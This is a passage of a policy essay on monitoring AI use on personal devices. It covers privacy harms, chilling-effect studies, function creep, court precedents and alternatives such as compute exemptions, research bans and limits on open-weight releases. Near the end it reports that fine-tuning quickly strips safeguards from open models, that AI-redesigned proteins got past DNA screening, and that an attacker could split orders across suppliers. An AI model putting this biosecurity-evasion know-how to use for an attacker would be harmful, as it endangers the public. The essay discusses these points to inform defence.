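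Forethought also warns that Plan A would help China catch up in both hardware and methods, so if the deal collapsed, China might win the race that followed. Forethought thinks a Chinese win would probably lead to a single global dictator, but expects the plan to reduce the risk of AI taking over by much more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship.

The claim that a race would concentrate power is persuasive, though it rests on forecasts that nobody can test yet. It supports controls on the companies and data centres in the race, but monitoring a student's graphics card wouldn't slow the race or stop anyone from winning it. Supporters of Plan A or the draft agreement therefore don't need to defend monitoring at home.

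### Why the share of dangerous users matters more

The share of devices a scheme covers is a poor measure of safety if dangerous people are better than others at avoiding monitoring.

Suppose 100 million people each own one capable device, and 1,000 of them would carry out a major attack if they could. A broad scheme puts oversight software on 99% of the devices, but 800 of the dangerous owners avoid it by using old or altered machines. A targeted scheme monitors only 1% of the devices, chosen through tips, suspicious purchases and ordinary police work, and reaches 600 of the dangerous owners. For simplicity, assume that monitoring always stops the people it reaches, and that each dangerous owner it misses independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying out an attack in a given year.

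| Scheme | Devices monitored | Dangerous owners reached | Dangerous owners missed | Chance of at least one attack in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 9.5% |
| Broad | 99 million | 200 | 800 | 7.7% |
| Targeted | 1 million | 600 | 400 | 3.9% |

The broad scheme monitors 99 times as many devices but reaches a third as many dangerous people. It also makes dangerous people a larger share of those with unmonitored AI. Before the scheme, one owner in 100,000 was dangerous. Afterwards, 800 of the million people without oversight software are dangerous, or one in 1,250.

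If the broad scheme doesn't weaken anyone's defences, it still reduces the risk, which supports the reply that a rule can be useful even if it doesn't stop everyone. But it removes a fifth of the attackers, so it would do more harm than good if losing defensive AI made each remaining attack more than 25% likelier to succeed, for instance by raising the success rate from 40% to over 50%. The targeted scheme removes three-fifths of the attackers. Starting from the same 40%, it would reduce the number of successful attacks unless every remaining attack succeeded, and it would leave nearly everyone's AI alone.

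These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how many dangerous people each scheme reaches. If the police could identify only 100 of the 1,000 in advance, the broad scheme would do better than the targeted one. Many criminals are also careless. The reports of child abuse images described earlier came from services that offenders could have avoided. Someone who spends months planning a mass killing might be more careful, but nobody has good data on how such people would respond to oversight software.

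### When the objection succeeds

The two harms arise under different conditions. Citizens become less safe if the rule takes away AI that they or their defenders would have used, dangerous people can easily avoid the rule, and security updates and early access don't make up for the loss. Even if every criminal complied with it, the rule could still concentrate power if it left people dependent on exempt institutions and nobody independent could see how those institutions used their own AI.

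| Rule | What law-abiding people lose | Who could still avoid it | Strength of the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of powerful devices | Some privacy, but no AI capability | People who buy stolen or unrecorded devices | Weak |
| Limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities | Large private clusters, which few individuals own | States with stockpiles and customers of large smuggling networks | Weak for individuals; serious if states can't verify each other's compliance |
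| Consumer chips that can't train models | Training at home on new machines | Owners of older chips | Moderate, and stronger if companies also stop publishing models |
| Level 4 software that blocks answers on every device | Private use of local models, and some defensive uses | Anyone with an old computer and a downloaded model | Strong |

A government could weaken the objection to the last rule by limiting the rule to suspects, giving independent defenders access to better models, and letting outsiders inspect the government's own use of AI. But a rule limited to suspects would miss unknown attackers. To justify a broader rule, the government would have to show that enough of these attackers would leave the monitoring software running on their own computers.

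## What would monitoring do to privacy and free expression, and would courts allow it?

Nearly everyone with oversight software on their computer would be innocent, so innocent people would bear most of the harm to privacy and free expression. How much harm monitoring does depends on what the software records and who can read the records.

### What a record of local AI use would reveal

A log of someone's conversations with a local model would often reveal more than their search history. People describe their problems to a chatbot in detail, giving it their symptoms and medication, or an email from their manager and the reply they would like to send. A model that summarises someone's inbox also processes messages from other people, who never agreed to have them processed or monitored. Many people run AI at home because their material is sensitive, so a government that read local conversations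 would probably see more private matters than a chatbot company does.

Records without any content can be revealing too. Guariglia (2026), an analyst at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, told a congressional committee that an AI model could identify the mosque someone attends from their visits to its website, their reactions to its posts and their phone's location during services. Level 3 data would give such a model more evidence. If a computer was idle from Friday evening to Saturday night every week for months, its owner might well be an observant Jew.

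### Companies already review some conversations

People who use AI through a company's website already accept some monitoring. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account and human reviewers had examined it. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025, eight months before the attack, but didn't alert the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". About a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police, according to reports quoted by Astral Codex Ten. OpenAI discovered the shooter's second account only after the shooter's name became public.

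OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for contacting the police. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time, and O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account today. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for the number of referrals, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the new criteria affected it. The total also doesn't show how many of the people referred were dangerous.

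Governments also ask for data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 requests for content in the first half of 2026, along with 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. So OpenAI volunteered more referrals in three months than it received requests for content in the previous six months.

A record can also reach people whom neither the user nor the company expected to see it. In December a California judge ordered the release of the shooter's conversations in lawsuits brought by victims, their families and the provincial government, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

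The case is some evidence that content monitoring can find a dangerous person early. It's weaker evidence that monitoring prevents attacks, since OpenAI identified the account and the attack still happened. Nobody knows what the police would have done with a referral. A lower threshold for referral would catch more people like the shooter, but also more people who were writing fiction or venting. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that people discuss violence for fictional, historical, political and personal reasons.

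Someone who dislikes OpenAI's rules can switch to another company or run a local model, but they would have no lawful alternative if the government required monitoring software on home computers. The government could also arrest them, which is a more serious penalty than having an OpenAI account closed.

### Do people hold back when they think someone is watching?

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid doing something legal for fear of attracting attention. Researchers had a rare chance to measure one after June 2013, when newspapers published Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA).

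Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and the Taliban, from January 2012 to August 2014. He took the subjects from a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. After the June 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance, views fell by roughly 20 to 30 percent, depending on how he measured the change, and a rising trend became a falling one. Articles on less sensitive subjects didn't show the same pattern.

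The study counted page views, so it can't show who stopped reading or why. The Boston Marathon bombing had also drawn attention to terrorism two months before the disclosures, and some of that interest would have faded anyway.

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2015) used Google data on 282 search terms in 11 countries. People rated how likely each term was to get them into trouble with the American government. Searches for the riskier terms fell by a few percent, much less than Penney's figure. But the fall is harder to blame on one news event because the comparison covers many terms and countries.

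*Under Surveillance* (Stoycheff, 2016) reports an experiment with 255 people. Some were reminded that the NSA monitors online activity, and then all of them saw an invented Facebook post about American airstrikes. The reminder made people less willing to share their opinion if they thought surveillance was justified and believed their opinion was in the minority. The experiment measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do.

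None of these studies involved AI or software on the participants' own computers. Such software might have a larger effect, since owners would know it was there every time they typed, but the effect might also fade as people got used to it. The journalist James Ball, who reported on Snowden's documents, thinks the world "largely shrugged" after some initial outrage. *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) describes people as mostly desensitised to surveillance.

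Even a small effect would matter at this scale. In the earlier example, 100 million people owned capable devices and 1,000 of them were dangerous. If monitoring made only 5% of the others avoid asking about their health, their legal rights or a political movement, it would affect about five million people. A government might consider it a success if would-be attackers also stopped asking questions, but the studies can't distinguish them from everyone else.

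### Cheap reading and function creep

When Snowden's documents appeared, the NSA was collecting far more than it could analyse. It struggled to give Congress examples of success. According to Ball, it could show only that the programme had helped catch one donation of $8,500 to a Somali terrorist group.

In *AI and Spying*, Schneier distinguishes surveillance, which records where people go and whom they talk to, from spying, which captures what they say. Computers made surveillance cheap decades ago, but spying still needed a person to listen, which AI can now do. AI can also search old conversations, so an official with no suspect in mind could ask who had discussed a particular protest in the past month.

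Monitoring conversations with AI would cost much less than hiring people to read them. Suppose each of the 1.5 billion computers in the earlier example produced one conversation of 2,000 tokens a day. If a person took ten minutes to read each one, a government would need about 31 million people working eight hours a day. An AI model that cost 10 cents per million tokens could read them all for $300,000 a day, or about $110 million a year. It would still make mistakes, and Guariglia warns that officials may approve its conclusions without checking them.

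Function creep becomes more tempting when reading the collected data takes little effort, because using a database for a new purpose may require only a new question. There is little direct evidence of function creep from the software mandates described earlier, but there is some from other monitoring systems, such as Singapore's COVID-19 app, TraceTogether. The government said that the app's data would be used only for contact tracing. In January 2021 it admitted that the police could also obtain the data, and had done so in a murder investigation. After public criticism, parliament limited police use to seven categories of serious crime.

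Section 702, an American law originally justified as a way to gather foreign intelligence, is a larger example. It lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, and these often include messages to and from Americans. A court opinion released in 2023 showed that the FBI had misused the database of these communications more than 278,000 times. The agency searched for information on people arrested at racial justice protests and on 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

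In both cases, officials found another use for data that already existed, which is a reason to care about how much a system collects as well as the rules for using it. Neither example proves that AI monitoring would spread in the same way, and Singapore's response shows that a legislature can narrow a system after a scandal.

### Is Plan A a surveillance plan?

Function creep was also central to the 2026 argument about Plan A. Scott Alexander, defending the plan in Astral Codex Ten, separates the direct effects of a rule from the effects of enforcing it. A ban on cocaine directly stops people from getting cocaine, but enforcing the ban has also led to no-knock raids and street searches. Alexander expects Plan A's chip rules to raise prices by perhaps a few percent and to need little enforcement against the public, because a few large companies make and own the chips. He guesses that regulation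 of AI chips would go from about average to stricter than in 95% of American industries.

He also argues that critics overlook monitoring that already exists. Export rules issued in January 2026 make chipmakers check their customers, banks monitor ordinary payments, and OpenAI reviews some chats. Plan A, by contrast, calls for "zero data retention" in consumer AI, meaning companies wouldn't keep people's conversations. This would give chatbot users more privacy than many have now, but it would make it harder for a company to notice someone like the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

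Alexander's comparison with controlled drugs such as Xanax is less reassuring than he intends because, as he mentions, pharmacies must enter each customer's purchase in a database that doctors across the state can read. Plan A has no equivalent for people who buy computers, but if a government extended it to homes, the result would be a Level 1 register.

Function creep has also occurred in the drug databases. Oregon's law required police to get a court order before seeing records in the state's database. The federal Drug Enforcement Administration demanded records with subpoenas that no judge had approved, and in 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that federal law overrode Oregon's requirement.

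Some readers of Astral Codex Ten doubted that a law could keep AI chips separate from the general-purpose chips in consumer products. One would accept limits only on hardware too powerful to run at home, and only if the limits rose as technology improved. Another complained that calling the plan "not a dystopian surveillance state" denied any trade-off. Defenders replied that specialised AI chips differ from gaming chips in ways a regulator can test. One noted that the proposed rules wouldn't affect consumer graphics cards, even though a related forum had about 250 posts on whether people could still build gaming computers.

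People in this debate often confuse what is in Plan A with what they expect governments to do. The plan's rules, including its possible limits on consumer hardware, would apply to companies, not individual owners. Critics predict that governments would widen the definition of an AI chip or use the inspection system as a first step towards monitoring individuals. It isn't possible to tell from the plan's wording whether they are right.

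Alexander is right that the plan as written doesn't put individuals under surveillance. The best reply comes from critics who doubt that the redesigned consumer chips are possible. Engineers haven't yet built a chip that handles games but not training, and whether Plan A can avoid surveillance depends partly on whether they can. If they can't, a government that still wanted to prevent training at home would probably have to turn to Level 3 software.

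### What counts as a search in American law

Courts have not yet ruled on oversight software for AI, so the closest American precedents involve homes, phones and company records. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. The government conducts a search when it intrudes on something a person reasonably expects to be private, and the police usually need a warrant from a judge to do so.

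In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents pointed a thermal imager at a house from the street to detect heat from lamps used to grow cannabis. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a search, even though the device showed only heat. In *Riley v. California* (2014), it ruled that the police generally need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone, because a phone holds so much private information.

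Under the third-party doctrine, people who voluntarily give information to a company can't normally object when the government gets it from that company. The Supreme Court applied this rule to dialled phone numbers in 1979. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) it refused to apply the rule to a phone network's records of where a customer had been.

The U.S. Supreme Court extended that protection in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a robbery at a Virginia credit union had Google identify phones that had been within 150 metres of the building. Google's records were accurate to about 20 metres and updated about every two minutes. The government argued that the data covered only a short period and that Chatrie had voluntarily turned on the location feature. The Court rejected both arguments and held that obtaining the data was a search.

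The privacy blog TeachPrivacy notes that the Court compared these location records with emails, documents and photographs, which "a user reasonably views as his own" even on a company's servers. Chatbot conversations seem to fit that description at least as well as location records do, although the Court didn't rule on them. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) calls the decision one of the Court's most important on the Fourth Amendment this century.

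The Court ruled 6–3, but it sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says it is still unclear whether the police can get a valid geofence warrant at all, or a valid warrant for everyone who typed a certain search term. A warrant for everyone who had asked an AI model about a particular poison would raise the same question.

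Google now keeps location history on people's phones, so investigators who served a warrant on the company would not get it. Local AI protects conversations in much the same way, but it also gives investigators a stronger reason to want access to the device itself.

### From the cloud to the bedroom

Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, asks how much the American government could make cloud companies reveal about customers who train AI. The article appeared before *Chatrie*, and it deals with companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Lu distinguishes between two kinds of information:

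- **Compute totals and account details:** these include who the customer is, how they paid, how much processing power they used and for how long. Cloud companies already record this to run their businesses, so the third-party doctrine probably leaves it unprotected.
- **Content:** this includes training data and the models themselves. Customers can encrypt it so that even the cloud company can't read it, and Lu thinks courts would probably protect it.

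A rule can lead companies to inspect their customers' content even if it never mentions content. In January 2024 the Commerce Department drafted a rule that would have made cloud companies report foreign customers' training runs if the resulting models could help with malicious hacking. To tell whether a model could do that, a company might have to examine the model or its training data.

The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict a company that searches its customers' files for its own reasons, such as protecting its reputation. Lu argues that if a law forced a company to inspect data it would otherwise leave alone, the company could become an agent of the government, and its searches would then have to meet constitutional standards. Appeals courts disagree about whether the police need a warrant to open a file that a company's software has flagged but no employee has seen.

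Lu's distinction is less useful when the computer is in a home. Cloud companies record processing time for billing, but no such record exists for someone's own graphics card. The government would have to create one by requiring software that measured use, so it couldn't describe the result as an ordinary business record or as something a private company had found for its own reasons. *Kyllo* would make the monitoring harder to defend, because hours of heavy computation are a clue to what someone is doing indoors, much as heat was in that case. Collecting a compute total from a home computer could therefore be a search, even if the same total in Amazon's records were unprotected.

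A government might try to avoid this by having manufacturers collect the data through their update services and then demanding it from them. *Chatrie* makes that riskier, because the Court refused to treat using a phone service as giving up privacy. Consent would also be a weak defence. Courts already disagree about whether accepting a company's terms allows a search, and a buyer who had to accept the same terms to own any legal computer would hardly be consenting freely.

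### Could companies or users object on free-speech grounds?

The First Amendment protects people from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. Since the 1990s, American courts have treated some computer code as speech, including encryption software that academics wanted to publish. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software that would bypass the security of a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple argued that this was compelled speech, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts settled the issue.

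Lu argues that making a cloud company build a backdoor would probably be unconstitutional, because encryption expresses the company's commitment to privacy and the backdoor would force it to contradict that commitment. The argument is contestable, because courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that simply makes a product work. A judge might see oversight software as a required feature that expresses no opinion, like a seat-belt alarm.

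Lu's argument is stronger for reporting requirements. Courts readily allow laws that make businesses disclose plain, uncontroversial facts, such as the size of a training run. They are stricter about laws that make a company give an opinion, such as whether a customer's model is dangerous.

Users would have their own claim against software that blocked answers. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled that a state couldn't punish someone merely for having obscene films at home, partly because people have a right to receive information. Courts haven't settled whether the same right covers text that a model generates on someone's own computer.

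The chilling effect alone may not be enough to bring a case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists had taken costly precautions because they feared surveillance. The Supreme Court dismissed their case because they couldn't show that the government was likely to intercept their communications. A law that put monitoring software on every computer would remove this obstacle, since each owner could show that the software was on their own machine.

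### Proportionality in Europe

European courts rely heavily on proportionality. A measure that interferes with privacy needs a clear legal basis and a legitimate aim, and it must not go further than necessary for that aim. The two courts that matter most here are the European Court of Human Rights, which applies a convention covering 46 countries, and the Court of Justice, which applies EU law.

*Podchasov v. Russia*, decided by the human rights court in February 2024, is the closest European case to Level 4. Russia's security service had ordered the messaging company Telegram to help decrypt messages from six terrorism suspects. Telegram said it couldn't do this without weakening encryption for everyone. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, complained to the court, which found that Russia had violated his right to private life because its law required companies to store everybody's messages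 and gave the security services access without adequate safeguards. The court also ruled that requiring decryption was disproportionate if it weakened security for all users.

In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the same court accepted that countries may intercept communications in bulk if independent bodies authorise and review the process. But it found that Britain's old system lacked some of the necessary safeguards.

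The Court of Justice has been stricter about records of everyone's communications. In 2014 it struck down an EU law that made phone and internet companies keep such records for at least six months. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it ruled that countries can't require companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data in order to fight crime, even serious crime. Countries may order retention for particular people or places, or wider retention for a limited time if they face a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable".

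A government would probably use that exception to justify monitoring AI. Its case would be strong if it had evidence that a particular downloadable model could help people make a biological weapon. Bostrom's argument that some future invention might be catastrophic seems too general to meet the test, and a permanent system would conflict with the required time limit.

The Court of Justice has been more lenient with data that reveals little about a person. In 2024 it allowed France to identify people suspected of online copyright infringement from their IP addresses, provided the authorities couldn't use the data to build a detailed picture of someone's private life.

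Those rulings concern communications companies. A 2008 judgment by Germany's Constitutional Court is more relevant to people's own computers. The court struck down a state law that let an intelligence agency secretly search computers over the internet, and recognised a right to the confidentiality and integrity of one's own IT systems. The authorities can still search computers this way, but only with evidence of a concrete danger to something as important as a person's life and, normally, a judge's approval.

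### The right to compute

Some American politicians want explicit protection for computing. In April 2025 Montana passed the Right to Compute Act, which protects people's ability to own and use computing resources for lawful purposes. The state may restrict that ability only when doing so is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. This resembles the strictest test American courts apply to laws restricting speech. The act also requires risk-management plans for critical infrastructure controlled by AI.

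Other states have tried to follow Montana. In 2025 New Hampshire lawmakers proposed adding a right to compute to the state constitution, and Ohio lawmakers introduced a bill similar to Montana's. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that writes model laws for states, has also promoted a version.

Montana's act would offer limited protection against these schemes. It binds only the state's own government, so Congress could still pass a national monitoring law, just as federal law overrode Oregon's privacy rule. A later legislature could also repeal the act. Preventing mass deaths would surely count as a compelling interest, leaving a court to decide whether the measure was narrow enough. The act covers restrictions on owning or using computers, and a register that only recorded who owned one might not qualify. The act would be most useful for challenging a state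 law that limited hardware or blocked a local model's answers.

### How the four levels would fare in court

The predictions in the table are for a law that covers everyone who owns an AI-capable personal device. They are based on related cases, and a court facing evidence of an imminent catastrophe might decide differently.

| Level | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Registration | Probably lawful | Probably lawful with limits on who can use the data |
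| 2. Location checks | Uncertain | Doubtful if frequent or precise |
| 3. Type of work | Probably a search, and hard to justify without a warrant | Probably disproportionate |
| 4. Content | Almost certainly unlawful | Almost certainly unlawful |

Registration has the strongest legal precedent. In *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a German law that requires phone companies to record the identity of people who buy prepaid SIM cards. The court considered the interference with privacy fairly limited because the register held names, addresses and phone numbers but no record of calls. A register of graphics cards would reveal about as much. In the United States, governments already register cars and some weapons, and the third-party doctrine would probably let them obtain a shop's sales records without a warrant.

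Court rulings on location checks are harder to predict. The timing checks described earlier give only a rough location, which is far less revealing than the 20 metres in *Chatrie*. The government could argue that knowing which country a laptop is in hardly invades anyone's privacy. But *Chatrie* also rejected the idea that something counts as a search only if it reveals enough. Owners could also cite *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which the Supreme Court ruled that attaching a tracking device to a suspect's car was a search, and argue that compulsory tracking software does the same to a computer.

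In 2018, an American appeals court ruled on a question similar to the one Level 3 raises. Naperville, Illinois, had installed smart meters that recorded each home's electricity use every 15 minutes. The court ruled that collecting this data was a search, because the data could reveal what was happening inside the home. It allowed the programme because the city's purpose was to run its electricity grid, not to prosecute anyone. But it warned that more frequent readings or easier police access could change the result. The workload classifier tested by Rahman and Tajdari takes a reading every second, 900 times as often as the meters, and its purpose would be to find people breaking a rule.

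Homes and data centres differ most in their legal protection against inspection. American law allows warrantless inspections of some closely regulated businesses, such as scrapyards and gun dealers, and Congress might be able to add AI data centres to that group. But since 1967, even a housing inspector has needed a warrant to enter a home if the occupant refuses. Inspectors can sometimes get one without evidence against a particular person, as part of an area-wide inspection programme. A government might seek similar warrants for computers, but continuous monitoring by software is much more intrusive than a yearly inspection of a building's wiring.

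Level 4 monitoring of everyone would conflict with *Riley* in the United States and with *Podchasov* in Europe. Police in both places can already search a suspect's computer with a judge's permission, and they routinely do. A universal Level 4 scheme would also let them read the conversations of people against whom they have no evidence, which is the part courts are least likely to accept.

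## Could the same risks be reduced without watching individuals?

A government that can't lawfully read everybody's conversations has other ways to reduce the danger from AI. It could regulate only the largest computers, restrict some research, slow down improvements in hardware, stop companies from releasing dangerous models, or make attacks harder to carry out. None of these has to start with monitoring software on anyone's laptop. But most of them work only until a dangerous model reaches home computers, so they may only postpone the pressure to monitor personal devices.

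### Exempting small users by rule

The simplest alternative is to regulate industrial-scale compute and explicitly exempt everyone else. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) suggests excluding consumer-scale hardware and non-AI chips from many controls, as a safeguard against lost privacy and concentrated power. Hardly any consumer could afford the computers that frontier AI needs, and inspectors can tell frontier AI work from other computing without looking very closely.

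Shavit's inspection system for data centres can't detect small training runs, which he sees as a further advantage because an authoritarian government couldn't use it to police them. This limit is better protection than a promise to leave them alone, which a later government could break.

Shavit acknowledges that the exemption leaves gaps. Small models can do serious harm, and his example is image-recognition models for terrorists' drones. Someone could also train a model illegally in a data centre, copy it undetectably and run it on consumer GPUs. He leaves both problems to other laws.

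Sastry and co-authors also want regulators to revisit the list of controlled technology periodically. This could help consumers if regulators dropped older chips as they became cheap, or hurt them if small machines became more dangerous and were added. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) argues that oversight of compute becomes more important as small models spread, and asks whether people using scattered hardware would rather disclose their names or their purposes. So even researchers who care about privacy can end up designing oversight for the people the exemption was meant to exclude.

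An exemption for consumer devices places no burden on their owners, but it can't stop the amount of compute needed for dangerous AI from falling. Unless something else does, the exemption only postpones the problem.

### Restricting research that lowers the compute needed

Scher and colleagues would restrict AI research itself, so that governments didn't have to keep lowering the limit on unmonitored clusters until it reached ordinary computers. They worry about sudden discoveries as well as steady progress, and cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at once.

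The proposed ban would cover research towards more capable general-purpose AI and research that would undermine the agreement's checks. Narrow uses such as self-driving cars would be exempt. Governments would enforce the ban through interviews with researchers, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. If the number is 10,000, the 1.5 billion computers in the earlier example outnumber the researchers by 150,000 to one. The researchers are a far smaller group to watch, but each of them would probably notice the monitoring more. The owner of a registered graphics card might never hear from the government again, whereas a researcher would have to account for their work in regular interviews.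 Scher and colleagues hope to use non-invasive methods, though it's hard to see how intelligence gathering on scientists could be entirely non-invasive.

The restrictions might cause a long delay. In the earlier example, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would fit on one graphics card after about five years if the compute needed fell threefold a year. If the ban slowed progress to a quarter of that pace, this would take about 21 years. But one more discovery as large as the transformer would shorten the wait by seven years.

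Barnett expects the ban to be difficult to enforce, partly because researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. The ban would also be far less effective if AI could do the research, and AI companies are racing to build AI that can.

Scher and colleagues compare their ban with existing limits on nuclear and chemical weapons research. But very few people study bomb design as a hobby, while many experiment with AI at home. If one of them could make an important discovery, a government might want to enforce the ban by inspecting personal computers, which the ban was meant to avoid. The ban therefore works best while serious progress needs large, well-funded organisations.

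### Slowing improvements in hardware

Restricting research doesn't stop computers from getting cheaper. If the price of computing power kept falling by 30% a year, those 21 years would shrink to about nine for someone with a fixed budget.

People who want to slow AI disagree about whether controls on hardware could make total surveillance unnecessary. Some think it is probably possible in principle to train superintelligence on a laptop, because today's methods are so inefficient. They support bans on AI data centres or powerful GPUs, which might delay superintelligence by years or even decades. But they expect that preventing it for centuries would require something like screening the computations on every laptop.

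Others reply that governments could keep home computers from becoming that powerful by stopping improvements in chips and restricting research into better algorithms. Governments could use the extra time to develop hardware that blocks dangerous programs without revealing what its owner does. One advocate thought these limits could hold for a century or more. A critic thought it more likely that in 10 to 15 years, a cluster too small to look like a data centre could train a model better than today's best.

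Much of this disagreement is about which trends would stop. A data centre with 100,000 H100s can perform roughly 10^20 operations a second, 100,000 times as many as a home machine that performs 10^15. The table shows how long a home machine at the same price would take to close that gap if hardware gets 30% cheaper each year and better methods cut the compute needed threefold. The table leaves out memory and training data, which would lengthen the time.

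| What keeps improving | Years until the home machine catches up with today's data centre |
|---|---|
| Hardware and methods | 8 |
| Methods only | 10 |
| Hardware only | 32 |
| Neither | Never |

In this example, freezing hardware alone gains only about two and a half years. A freeze is much more valuable if research has also stopped, so the optimists need both policies to last.

Another proposal is to restrict chips costing more than about $1,000 to signed code, meaning programs that an approved body has authorised. iPhones and game consoles already work roughly like this, and most owners don't mind. But manufacturers chose those restrictions, and a buyer who dislikes them can get an ordinary PC. A law covering every powerful chip would remove that alternative, and a $1,000 threshold would include the RTX 5090.

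Requiring programs to be signed wouldn't be enough to stop misuse either. A program like Ollama can run a harmless model or a dangerous one, so the approved body would have to authorise models too. Like Buterin's weekly signatures, the scheme needn't report anything about the owner, but it would let that body decide which AI people may use at home.

Slower hardware would burden nearly everyone who uses computers, including scientists and film studios with no connection to dangerous AI. It might delay training AI at home for decades if research also stopped, but it would not stop people from running finished models that work on existing machines.

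### Limiting the release of open-weight models

Governments could prevent that situation by stopping dangerous models from becoming public. They would have to act before publication, because developers lose control of a model once its parameters are released (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

If developers could build safeguards that users couldn't remove, restricting releases would be much less necessary, but so far they haven't managed it. Users can remove safeguards by fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a few dozen steps of fine-tuning have often been enough, and the best defences that outsiders had tested lasted only several hundred steps.

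Researchers reported a much better result in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), where they removed harmful material from the training data so that the model wouldn't learn it. The model then resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, although they acknowledged that this wasn't much in absolute terms. For a model with seven billion parameters, that much fine-tuning takes about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the amount that would need approval under the draft agreement. The graphics card in the earlier example could do it in about 35 hours, if its memory allowed. Good examples of dangerous biology to train on might be harder to find than the computing time.

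*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) casts doubt on even that result, arguing that the resistance came from how the model's parameters were represented. Changing the representation of an unfiltered model took little compute and produced the same apparent resistance. If this is right, filtering may do little or nothing to stop tampering.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove safeguards. But highly motivated attackers matter most here, and the report adds that they could also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

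That leaves governments to decide which models developers may release. In July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory tests for cyber risks, biological risks and alignment (whether a model behaves as intended). The tests would cover all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Anthropic sells closed models and could gain from restrictions on open ones, but the tests would apply to its own models too.

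Many technology companies signed a letter, published by Microsoft (2026), saying that open-weight AI can strengthen competition and reduce risk. Amodei agreed with much of it, but not with its claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Testing each model is more sensible than assuming that wide access favours either side, provided the tests can detect dangerous abilities. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, warns that policy could make open models "a permanent second class citizen" and says governments are trying out new rules with minimal oversight.

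The rules would also have to be international. On 13 June 2026, the day after the American order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model anyone could download. A day later Rio de Janeiro's city government published one built on Alibaba's Qwen, Lawfare reports. Both releases show how many organisations a rule would have to cover, although their timing doesn't show that either model was as dangerous as Mythos.

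President Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a July speech, but also called for AI to stay secure and controllable. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing hasn't decided how to balance the two. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because they would endanger China too.

American courts might also object. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether a model's parameters count as speech, but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

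Limits on releases burden developers first, but also the researchers and hobbyists who would have used the models privately. If the limits stopped every dangerous release and theft, nobody would need to look for those models on personal devices, but a single failure could put a dangerous model into circulation permanently.

### Guarding the points where harm occurs

Other defences don't depend on keeping the model secret. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check their customers and screen their orders.

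Screening software usually compares each order with known dangerous sequences and flags it if one of them is the best match. *Beyond sequence similarity* explains that this works for known threats and close variants, but can miss a dangerous sequence that doesn't resemble them. The software also flags some harmless sequences.

AI can exploit that weakness by redesigning a protein so that it keeps its function but has a less familiar sequence. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* describes a test by Wittmann and colleagues in which AI-designed versions of certain proteins always got past at least one screening system. After the researchers patched the software, it flagged 97% of the AI-designed versions.

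A later test covered orders split into small pieces. Two of four patched tools reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), according to *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. This exceeded the standard in the American government's screening framework. The other two tools also improved after upgrades.

If each redesigned sequence had an independent 3% chance of passing screening, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting one through in 23 attempts. But the attacker would probably leave a trail of flagged orders, and many of the redesigned proteins might not work. The trail would be useful only if companies kept records and shared warnings. Otherwise, the attacker could spread the orders among several suppliers or choose one that didn't screen at all.

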